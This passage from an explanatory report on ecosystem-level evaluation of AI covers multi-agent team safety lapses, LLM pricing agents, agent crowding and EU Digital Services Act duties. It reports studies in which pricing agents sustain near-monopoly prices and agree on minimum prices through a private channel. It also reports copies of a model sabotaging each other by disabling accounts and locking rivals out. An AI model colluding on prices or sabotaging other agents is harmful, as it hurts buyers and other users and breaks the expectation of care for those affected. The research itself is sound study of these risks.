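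Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. Each programmer had one part of the program to write. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real records, to notice missed cases, or to fix the problem when they noticed it. Developers usually want an agent to stay within its assignment, but here no agent was assigned to make sure the finished program was safe.

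Across all models, the single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more cases than the team's. A statistical adjustment for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it reduced the gap to four points. This is good evidence, but not proof, that these three behaviours explain most of the gap. The adjustment can't rule out other differences between the runs, and the language model that labelled the agents' behaviour had access to each run's result, which may have biased its labels. In a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

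The remedies support the explanation more directly. Here is how they compared on the sepsis task:

- **One programmer in charge of safety.** This agent could change any file. On average its team caught 26 points more cases than the ordinary team, though the results were uneven for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1.
- **A safety document.** The manager wrote down what the whole program had to achieve before dividing up the work. This added 15 points, without making agents test the program more often. It seems to have made each of them more cautious.
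- **Both together.** This added 32 points and was the only change that reliably brought every model's team up to the level of a single agent.
- **Reviews, or responsibility for everyone.** Having agents check one another's work didn't close the gap, and neither did telling every programmer that she was personally responsible for safety. A group chat helped some models in part.

The combination was also the most reliable fix for the recommender task, although Opus 4.6's team stayed eight points behind. In a third task, writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised Opus 4.1's team above the single agent. Appointing a lead helps when a team needs a decision that no agent thinks is its own to make. It helped the research groups in *Worse Together*, where nobody had been deciding which jobs mattered most, but not the personal assistants, whose problem was unread messages.

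### Prices without an agreement

In the experiments so far, agents did worse by acting alike, but sellers can gain from it at their customers' expense. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) let pricing agents compete in two simulated markets.

In the first market, an item costs 0.10 to supply, buyers will pay up to 0.36, and all 1,000 buyers go to the cheapest seller. If two sellers charge 0.36, each earns 0.26 × 500 = 130. If one of them drops its price by one step, to 0.347, it sells to all the buyers and earns 0.247 × 1,000 = 247. Each seller has a strong reason to undercut the other, so in equilibrium the price is close to cost. In the second market, the products differ, so a seller with a slightly higher price keeps some customers.

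The researchers measure prices with an index:

index = (price − competitive price) / (joint-profit price − competitive price)

The joint-profit price is what the sellers would charge if they acted as one company. An index of 0 means full competition and 1 means a shared monopoly. In the second market, the index is 0 at a price of 1.473 and 1 at a price of 1.925, so a price of 1.70 has an index of 0.50. The index rises above 1 if sellers charge more than the joint-profit price. In the first market, the index is 0 when the price equals the cost of 0.10 and 1 when it reaches the ceiling of 0.36.

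Bichler and colleagues set up the same Gemini model in different ways. A "raw-history" agent sees every recent price, including its rival's, and sets a new price each period. A "summary" agent sees only a summary of how its own prices have done, and gives a probability for each price instead of a single one. In the second market, the raw-history agent's prices depended heavily on its rival:

| Rival of the raw-history agent | Runs | Agent's index | Rival's index |
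|---|---|---|---|
| Another raw-history agent | 3 | 1.11 | 0.91 |
| A rule that always undercuts by one step | 2 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| The same model and history, but giving probabilities | 6 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| A fixed joint-profit price | 3 | 0.44 | 1.03 |
| An algorithm that learns only from its own profits (Exp3) | 3 | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| An algorithm that works out what every price would have earned | 5 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

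There were few runs, but prices clearly depended on which agents were competing. Pairs of language models that saw each other's prices kept them high, while a quick conventional algorithm brought them down to the competitive level. In the auction among 110 models, a close rival made the auction work better, but in this market two copies of one agent charged about as much as a monopoly would.

In the first market, each sale creates a surplus of 0.26, the difference between the most the buyer would pay and what the item costs the seller. The price determines how the buyer and seller split that surplus.

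| Sellers in the first market | Runs | Average price paid | Buyers' share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two summary agents | 10 | 0.113 | 95% |
| A summary agent and a conventional algorithm | 10 for each of four algorithms | 0.142 to 0.173 | 72% to 84% |
| Two raw-history agents | 5 | 0.322 | 15% |
| One of each, both seeing prices | 1 | 0.356 | 2% |
| One of each, the summary agent not seeing its rival's price | 1 | 0.260 | 39% |
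| One raw-history agent and two summary agents, all seeing prices | 1 | 0.118 | 93% |
| Four raw-history agents | 1 | 0.360 | 0% |

Each mixed group was run only once, with summary agents that updated every period, so the exact figures could easily change. Still, the runs show that agents with different set-ups can keep prices high, and that adding sellers doesn't always lower prices. In the run where both agents saw prices, the raw-history agent stayed at the price ceiling while the other matched it or charged one step less.

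The information the agents received mattered more than the form of their answers. In a separate set of tests in the second market, two agents given full histories had an average index of 0.97. The average fell to 0.53 when they received summaries instead, to 0.56 when they couldn't see each other's prices, and to 0.31 with both changes. Hiding prices alone had an inconsistent effect, with the index ranging from about 0.25 to 0.93 across runs.

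The prompts prohibited agents from communicating with competitors. The raw-history prompt put long-run profit first, but a version of the summary agent with the same instruction still priced close to cost. A regulator who read only the prompts would therefore miss the difference in pricing. A company that tested its raw-history agent against a copy would see excellent profits, but the score would not show that they came from buyers paying higher prices.

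Anthropic found similar coordination among three to eight agents in a pricing game. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny on a public list.

### Different prompts and newer models

Small changes in wording can reverse these results. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari showed in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026) that whether agents moving around a circle synchronize can depend on how the prompt describes the others' positions. At the stronger of two settings, GPT agents synchronized when they read numerical summaries but not when they read histograms, and Claude agents did the reverse. In the road game, one rewording of the warning had the same effect as the original, while another cut the average journey from 95 minutes to 83. All the road prompts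 also included an instruction to think about how others would react, which probably encouraged agents to outguess one another.

The harm from crowding also depends on the payoffs. Crowding at server A does no harm if only six jobs remain or there is time for another round, and in those tests Haiku and Luna completed every job that could be completed. Identical behaviour is therefore a warning sign only when the resource can't serve everyone who picks it.

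Newer or more careful models don't reliably solve the problem. GPT-5.4 mini got stuck on one road without extended reasoning, but with it, travel times under the warning averaged 70 to 75 minutes. The newer GPT-6 Luna got stuck only with reasoning on, and then even the tip without a warning was enough to cause it. The warning raised travel times by only three minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and five for Gemini 3.5 Flash, partly because they already tended to avoid the road in the tip. Mythos Preview, the most capable model in *Aligning AI Teams*, had the largest gap between team and single agent on the sepsis task and the smallest, three points, on the recommender.

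Anthropic's tests show clearer progress where agents can talk to one another. In one test, three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language and without knowing about the others. Copies of every model tested began to sabotage one another, for instance by disabling accounts. In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or was never settled, but 98% of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one agent had locked the others out. In another test, groups of four agents had to choose an option by combining facts that only some members knew. Mythos 5 groups chose the right one about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for other models and nearly 100% for a single agent with all the facts.

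Better reasoning helps agents recognize a conflict and negotiate. It helps less when copies of an agent have to choose at the same moment from the same facts, because they may all reach the same answer. In the server test, Sol and Opus 5.5 both used extended reasoning but still crowded onto server A when every agent had the same input.

### Outside the laboratory

Agents already share real resources. Paliskara and colleagues point to computing clusters, queues for merging code and DoorDash's group food orders, and cite a forecast that one product, Claude Code, would write over 20% of public changes on the code-hosting site GitHub by the end of 2026. They also cite two incidents involving OpenAI's agents, one at the AI company Hugging Face and one in which a swarm took over a public wiki. These incidents show that groups of agents can do harm outside a test, but the agents involved shared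 a goal, so the incidents are little evidence of how often different users' agents interfere with one another.

Anthropic's test with the three programming languages comes closest to ordinary use, because it was based on behaviour Anthropic had seen in a real deployment. Anthropic doesn't report how common that behaviour was. None of the experiments on roads, servers, shared budgets or prices measured agents working for real customers, so their effect sizes can't be used to estimate effects in any actual market.

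Real agents also have different users, histories and instructions, and they run on different models, so Anthropic expects them to behave less alike than the agents in these tests, though still more alike than people would. How much that variety helps is still unknown, and Ezaki and colleagues haven't yet tested a group that mixes several companies' models under the same warning.

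## What an ecosystem-level evaluation has to measure

A developer can test one model with a set of questions and the right answers, but evaluating an ecosystem also requires finding out what else people could have used, what they chose, and how everyone else reacted. In simulations of agents on roads and servers, researchers could record all of this because they ran every agent. In a real market, companies, schools, hospitals and users each hold part of the information.

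### Six quantities and who holds the data

| Quantity | Data needed | Who holds them | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The options each person really has | Prices, languages, devices, contracts, and which products people know about | Users, employers, schools | Survey a random sample of people |
| The spread of outcomes | The result each person gets, or would get, from each model | Schools, hospitals and employers, while providers have only their own logs | Run every model on the same sample of real cases and report results by group |
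| A model's added value | Outcomes and choices with and without the model | Each provider, for its own customers | Subtract the average benefit without the model from the benefit with it |
| Responses of users, creators and developers | Switching, new content, prices, investment plans | Providers, platforms and rival developers | Experiments on closed markets, and models fitted to past behaviour |
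| The path over time | Repeated measurements of the same people, with the dates of updates and closures | Often nobody, unless someone starts early | Follow a panel and report at dates fixed in advance |
| The world without the deployment | Results for similar people who didn't get the model | Whoever controls the launch | Release the model in randomly chosen places first |

A list of the products on sale overstates people's options. Suppose there are three models, each wrong for 20% of people, with independent errors. If everybody can use all three, only 0.8% of people have no model that works for them. If half of them can use just one, because their employer bought it or it is the only one in their language, the figure is 10.4%. An evaluator filling in a failure matrix should leave out, for each person, the models they can't use.

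A model's added value depends on the other models:

added value of model j = W(all models) − W(all models except j)

Here W is user welfare. The result can be negative if the model draws people away from something better. It can also understate a useful model's value because, as with irreplaceability, two identical copies may each score zero even though users would suffer if both disappeared. An evaluator worried about a shared supplier should measure the effect of removing whole groups of models together.

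Responses are harder to measure. A provider's logs show that a customer left, but not where she went or whether she was better off there. Developers keep their plans confidential, and often haven't decided what to do yet. An evaluator therefore needs a theory of how people react. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) argues for writing such theories down as "formal interaction models" and using them to specify, monitor, anticipate and control the interaction between AI and users.

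The bank whose forecasts raise the default rate illustrates the four uses. The model, default rate = 10 + 0.5 × prediction, specifies the interaction. The bank can monitor the interaction by checking the 0.5 against records of similar borrowers who received different forecasts. It can anticipate, before launch, that defaults will settle at 20%. It can also control the outcome by making interest rates depend less on the forecast. If that halved the effect to 0.25, defaults would settle at 13.3%.

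Dean and colleagues also list measurability as a consideration in designing such a model. Many theories of recommender systems would do badly on this, since hardly anyone has measured creators' costs or users' tolerance for clickbait.

To compare outcomes with what would have happened without the deployment, evaluators have to collect baseline data before launch, because they can't collect it afterwards. They usually estimate the deployment's effect as the change among people who got the model minus the change among similar people who didn't. This estimate fails if the deployment also affects the second group, for example by causing a competing service to shut down everywhere.

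### Whose benefit counts, and how much

All six quantities depend on a definition of benefit. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, propose to take it from welfare economics, the study of how to divide limited resources for the good of society. Their general formula is

welfare = average over people of { weight × benefit }

In a welfare function, the benefit is what a person gets from the decisions that follow from a prediction, and the weight is how much that person's benefit counts. Accuracy is the special case in which a right answer is worth 1 to everybody, a wrong one is worth 0, and all the weights are equal, so someone who maximises accuracy has chosen a welfare function, perhaps without realising it.

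Suppose a model can be right either for 60 people who would each gain 1 from a correct answer, or for another 40 who would each gain 2. Serving the 60 gives higher accuracy, but serving the 40 gives a larger total benefit, 80 rather than 60. However, if people discover that the developer serves those who claim to gain most, everyone has a reason to claim a gain of 2. Rosenfeld and Xu stress this difficulty, which is why they don't regard their proposal as ordinary accuracy with weights attached.

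The main example is a school with money to help some students pass a final exam. The school trains a model on data from earlier students to predict which students the help would enable to pass. Even if the model is accurate, its accuracy doesn't measure who gets the help, whether the chosen students turn up, whether others learn to look qualified, or how much passing is worth to each student.

Critics of welfare economics object that comparing one person's benefit with another's is subjective, and that somebody has to act as the "social planner" who sets the weights. Rosenfeld and Xu acknowledge these criticisms and regard other approaches as complementary. Evaluators can't avoid choosing weights, since equal weights are a choice too. The formula specifies what to measure, but evaluators still have to get the data on benefit from exam results, health records or surveys.

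### A fourth tutor enters the market

In an invented example, three maths tutoring systems, A, B and C, serve a country's schools, and another company wants to release a fourth, D. The evaluation counts a pupil as benefiting if they pass the year-end exam. Of every 1,000 pupils, 300 are learning in a second language, 100 have dyscalculia (a severe difficulty with numbers), and the other 600 are in neither group.

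| Pupils | Pass rate with A / B / C / D | Users without D: A / B / C | Users with D: A / B / C / D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither difficulty (600) | 80 / 70 / 60 / 85% | 450 / 100 / 50 | 240 / 40 / 20 / 300 |
| Second language (300) | 50 / 70 / 50 / 60% | 50 / 200 / 50 | 20 / 160 / 20 / 100 |
| Dyscalculia (100) | 20 / 30 / 80 / 20% | 10 / 10 / 80 | 10 / 0 / 70 / 20 |

The pass rates come from a study that assigned pupils to tutors at random, because keener pupils might otherwise choose one system and make it look better than it is. The evaluation then goes like this:

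1. **Score each system alone.** If all pupils used D, 71% would pass. The figure for B, the best of the existing systems, is 66%. An ordinary test would end here, in favour of release.
2. **Check the options.** Twenty of the pupils with dyscalculia go to schools that haven't bought C, the only system that works well for them.
3. **Measure the existing market.** With their present choices, 719 pupils in 1,000 pass. This is already better than the 710 who would pass if everybody used D.
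4. **Find the most that D could add.** If every pupil used the best system available to her, 760 would pass without D and 790 with it. All 30 of the extra passes would go to pupils with neither difficulty.
5. **Run a trial.** The evaluator releases D in 20 randomly chosen districts for a year and compares them with 20 others. In the districts with D, 741 pupils in 1,000 pass, and in the others 719. The year before, the figure was 709 in both, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited D with 32 extra passes. The right number is 22.
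6. **Ask what the trial can't show.** In the trial districts, C's share fell from 18% of pupils to 11%. The trial covered only 5% of the country, so C's business barely suffered. After a national launch it would have 110 pupils in every 1,000, and its accounts show that it needs 115 to cover its costs.

If C closes and its pupils move to D, the results are much worse:

| Pupils who pass | Without D | With D | With D, after C closes |
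|---|---|---|---|
| Neither difficulty (600) | 460 | 487 | 492 |
| Second language (300) | 190 | 192 | 194 |
| Dyscalculia (100) | 69 | 62 | 20 |
| All (1,000) | 719 | 741 | 706 |

Whether D should go ahead depends on the probability p that C closes. D adds 22 passes if C survives and removes 13 if it doesn't, so the expected change is 22 − 35p, which is positive if p is below 63%. If the evaluator puts p at 40%, because C might still find an investor or raise its prices, the expected gain is 8 passes and D should go ahead.

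That calculation gives every pupil the same weight. If a pass by a pupil with dyscalculia counts double, D adds 15 when C survives and subtracts 62 when it doesn't, and the threshold falls to 19%. At a probability of 40%, the evaluator should now refuse. The evidence is the same in both cases, so an evaluator who reported only the verdict would hide that it depends on how the pupils are weighted.

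D's developer also has a better option than yes or no, which is to have D refer pupils with dyscalculia to C in schools that have it. The ten pupils who had left C for D would return to C, which would keep 120 pupils in 1,000 and stay in business, and 747 pupils would pass. D's score would fall from 71% to 69% on a benchmark that counted each referral as a failure.

These figures overstate the trial's precision. If pass rates in different districts vary by about 3 percentage points for unrelated reasons, the 95% interval around the 2.2-point gain in a trial of this size would be roughly 0.3 to 4.1 points. The estimate for pupils with dyscalculia, a tenth of the total, would be even less precise.

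### What developers and testers report

Developers usually release a new model with a model card or system card, a document that describes the model and the tests they ran. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined 186 such reports by developers at release and 248 sources published later, mostly by outsiders. They scored each report from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the result) on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and the working conditions of people who label data.

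Developers' own reports scored 0.77 on average, and outsiders' reports scored 2.64. The gap probably overstates how much more care outsiders took. The researchers found the outside studies by searching for each subject, so those studies nearly always covered it, while a developer got a zero for every subject it left out. The scores also measure how detailed the reporting was, not how good the evaluation was. Even so, some omissions are clear. Only 8% of developers' release reports mentioned the working conditions of data workers, and reporting on environmental impact dropped after the third quarter of 2023, although developers had already shown they could do it.

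In one of ten interviews, a person at a company said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". An ecosystem evaluation would rarely meet the first two conditions, since it might show that a popular product leaves some people worse off.

The survey by Reuel and colleagues left out effects on society and on the ecosystem because these depend on how people use a model. It also excluded reports produced with outside testers like the UK government's AI Security Institute, because those deal with other subjects, such as biosecurity. The survey therefore can't show how many system cards or government tests cover interacting agents or feedback from users. Some developers do study such effects, as Anthropic did with its groups of agents. But according to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, leading developers have tied their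 release decisions to capability thresholds, which concern what a single model can do.

A useful system card entry on multi-agent tests would include the number of agents, the models they ran and the information they shared, because each of these changed the results on the simulated roads and servers.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* examines how benchmarks affect a market. It simulates six providers, a benchmark publisher, a regulator, funders, the media and 51 groups of consumers. Providers invest in whatever seems to raise their scores. The study compares each benchmark's scores with the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs it matches best, and tests whether keeping the questions secret narrows the gap between the two. In ten runs in which language models made the decisions, secrecy narrowed the gap on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three: clinical reasoning, legal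 reasoning and following instructions.

A secret test may weight skills slightly differently from the public version. Suppose a provider scores 50 on knowledge and 70 on reasoning, and a public medical test weights knowledge at 65% and reasoning at 35%. The provider gets 57. If the secret version weights them at 45% and 55%, the provider gets 61, although it serves doctors no better.

The researchers chose these weights, and recalculating the final scores with the secret weights reproduces the direction of the change on all 13 benchmarks. So the result mostly follows from the weights, though the providers' investments also matter, because the same calculation on their starting skills gets the direction wrong on three benchmarks. The researchers describe the simulation as a way to generate hypotheses, not as a predictor. This hypothesis is worth testing because secrecy is a common remedy for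 models that have memorised the questions, but it doesn't make a test resemble what people need.

### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) already requires some companies to look beyond their own product. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, of which the law firm Slaughter and May counts 28. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), these companies must identify and assess systemic risks from the design, functioning or use of their services, including their algorithms. The risks include illegal content and harm to human rights, civic debate, elections, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. The companies must also reduce these risks, undergo independent audits and give researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual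 turnover.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), and it has until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function. Most people use ChatGPT for conversations that may not involve a search, and it is still unsettled whether the duties cover those conversations. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI should also assess how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers, because the DSA lists media pluralism among the risks. That would be an ecosystem question because it concerns creators who are neither OpenAI's customers nor its contracted suppliers.

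In April 2026, Italy's communications regulator asked the European Commission to assess whether Google's AI search features harm news publishers (Reuters, *Italy's media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools*, 2026). The campaign group AlgorithmWatch has requested Google's data on how its AI-written summaries affect traffic to other websites.

The DSA gives researchers two routes to data. Article 40(12) covers information already public on a service. Article 40(4) also covers private data, which can include people's recommendation histories and internal documents, according to the Weizenbaum Institute. Under Article 40(4), national regulators vet the researchers, and the research must concern systemic risks in the EU or what companies do about them. These routes matter more now that older ones have closed. X withdrew its free research access in 2023, and Meta shut its CrowdTangle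 tool a year later (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

Regulators began assessing applications in October 2025. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that by May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests but had received no data. Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September that AlgorithmWatch was already using its access, which would mean that at least one request had succeeded, but AlgorithmWatch's own announcement describes only a request. Researchers using the public route have met inconsistent forms, stalling and poor data.

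Scott and Jahangir (2026) write in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that companies, in their own reports, describe generative AI as a source of risk in almost every area but don't address whether users are safe. TikTok, for instance, reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year. Without the number it missed, nobody can tell what share of AI-generated videos that is.

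The law also requires each company to assess only the risks of its own service, a problem that more data wouldn't fix. If ten platforms adopt the same ranking rule, each can truthfully report that it has little power over creators, and no company has to add up the effects.

Privacy law limits what evaluators can collect. To find the pupils whom D harms, someone has to know which pupils have dyscalculia, and that is health information. The European Data Protection Board says in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) that a company that identifies systemic risks will probably have to carry out a separate data protection assessment.

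Another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, makes Google share anonymised search data with rival search engines, including chatbots that search. The European Commission set out the details in July 2026 in its *Alphabet specification proceedings*. The situation resembles the one in Jagadeesan and colleagues' theory, where better data for every provider can leave some users worse off, so it would be worth measuring both how much the rivals improve and how well users are served.

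### Control, prediction and cost

Developers can object to answering for outcomes they don't control, such as whether C closes, and it would be unfair to hold D's developer responsible for everything that happens to pupils. But the developer decides whether D refers pupils to C, and it can foresee what happens if D doesn't. The DSA similarly covers "actual or foreseeable" effects and requires companies to take reasonable measures against them.

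The objection is more serious when several companies cause a harm together. Suppose C has 180 of every 1,000 pupils, and two new tutors each take 40 of them. C would survive with the 140 that either tutor alone would leave it, but together they leave it with 100, and it closes. Each developer could run a careful evaluation and correctly find that its own product is harmless. Only someone who sees the whole market, such as a regulator or the schools that buy the systems, can detect the combined harm, so a duty on developers is not enough.

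A second complaint, often correct, is that equilibrium models predict poorly. In the simulated market of AI systems, the best system got 24% of the traffic under one plausible assumption about users' memory and 91% under another. Such a model is little use to an evaluator who needs the exact share, but many decisions require less precision. In the tutoring example, the evaluator only has to judge whether C's chance of closing is above or below 63%. Ignoring responses in a test also amounts to predicting that nobody will respond, which is wrong for most products that people can choose. A fair comparison of the two methods would record both predictions before a launch and check them against what happens. Few companies do this publicly, so there is little evidence of how well either method predicts.

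Finally, single-model tests are easy to run, and their results can be compared over time. D's score of 71% will mean the same thing next year, while the value it adds to the other models changes whenever a rival improves. The tests are worth keeping for this reason, and the tutoring evaluation couldn't have started without them. Some ecosystem measures take almost no extra work. If benchmark publishers released every model's answer to every question, anyone could calculate which questions all the models fail and what each model adds to the rest.

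District trials and panels are too expensive to require for every release. The DSA sensibly limits the cost by reserving its heaviest duties for services with many users, but a threshold on total users misses small services that a few people depend on. For example, only 18% of pupils use C, but they include 64 of the 69 pupils with dyscalculia who pass.
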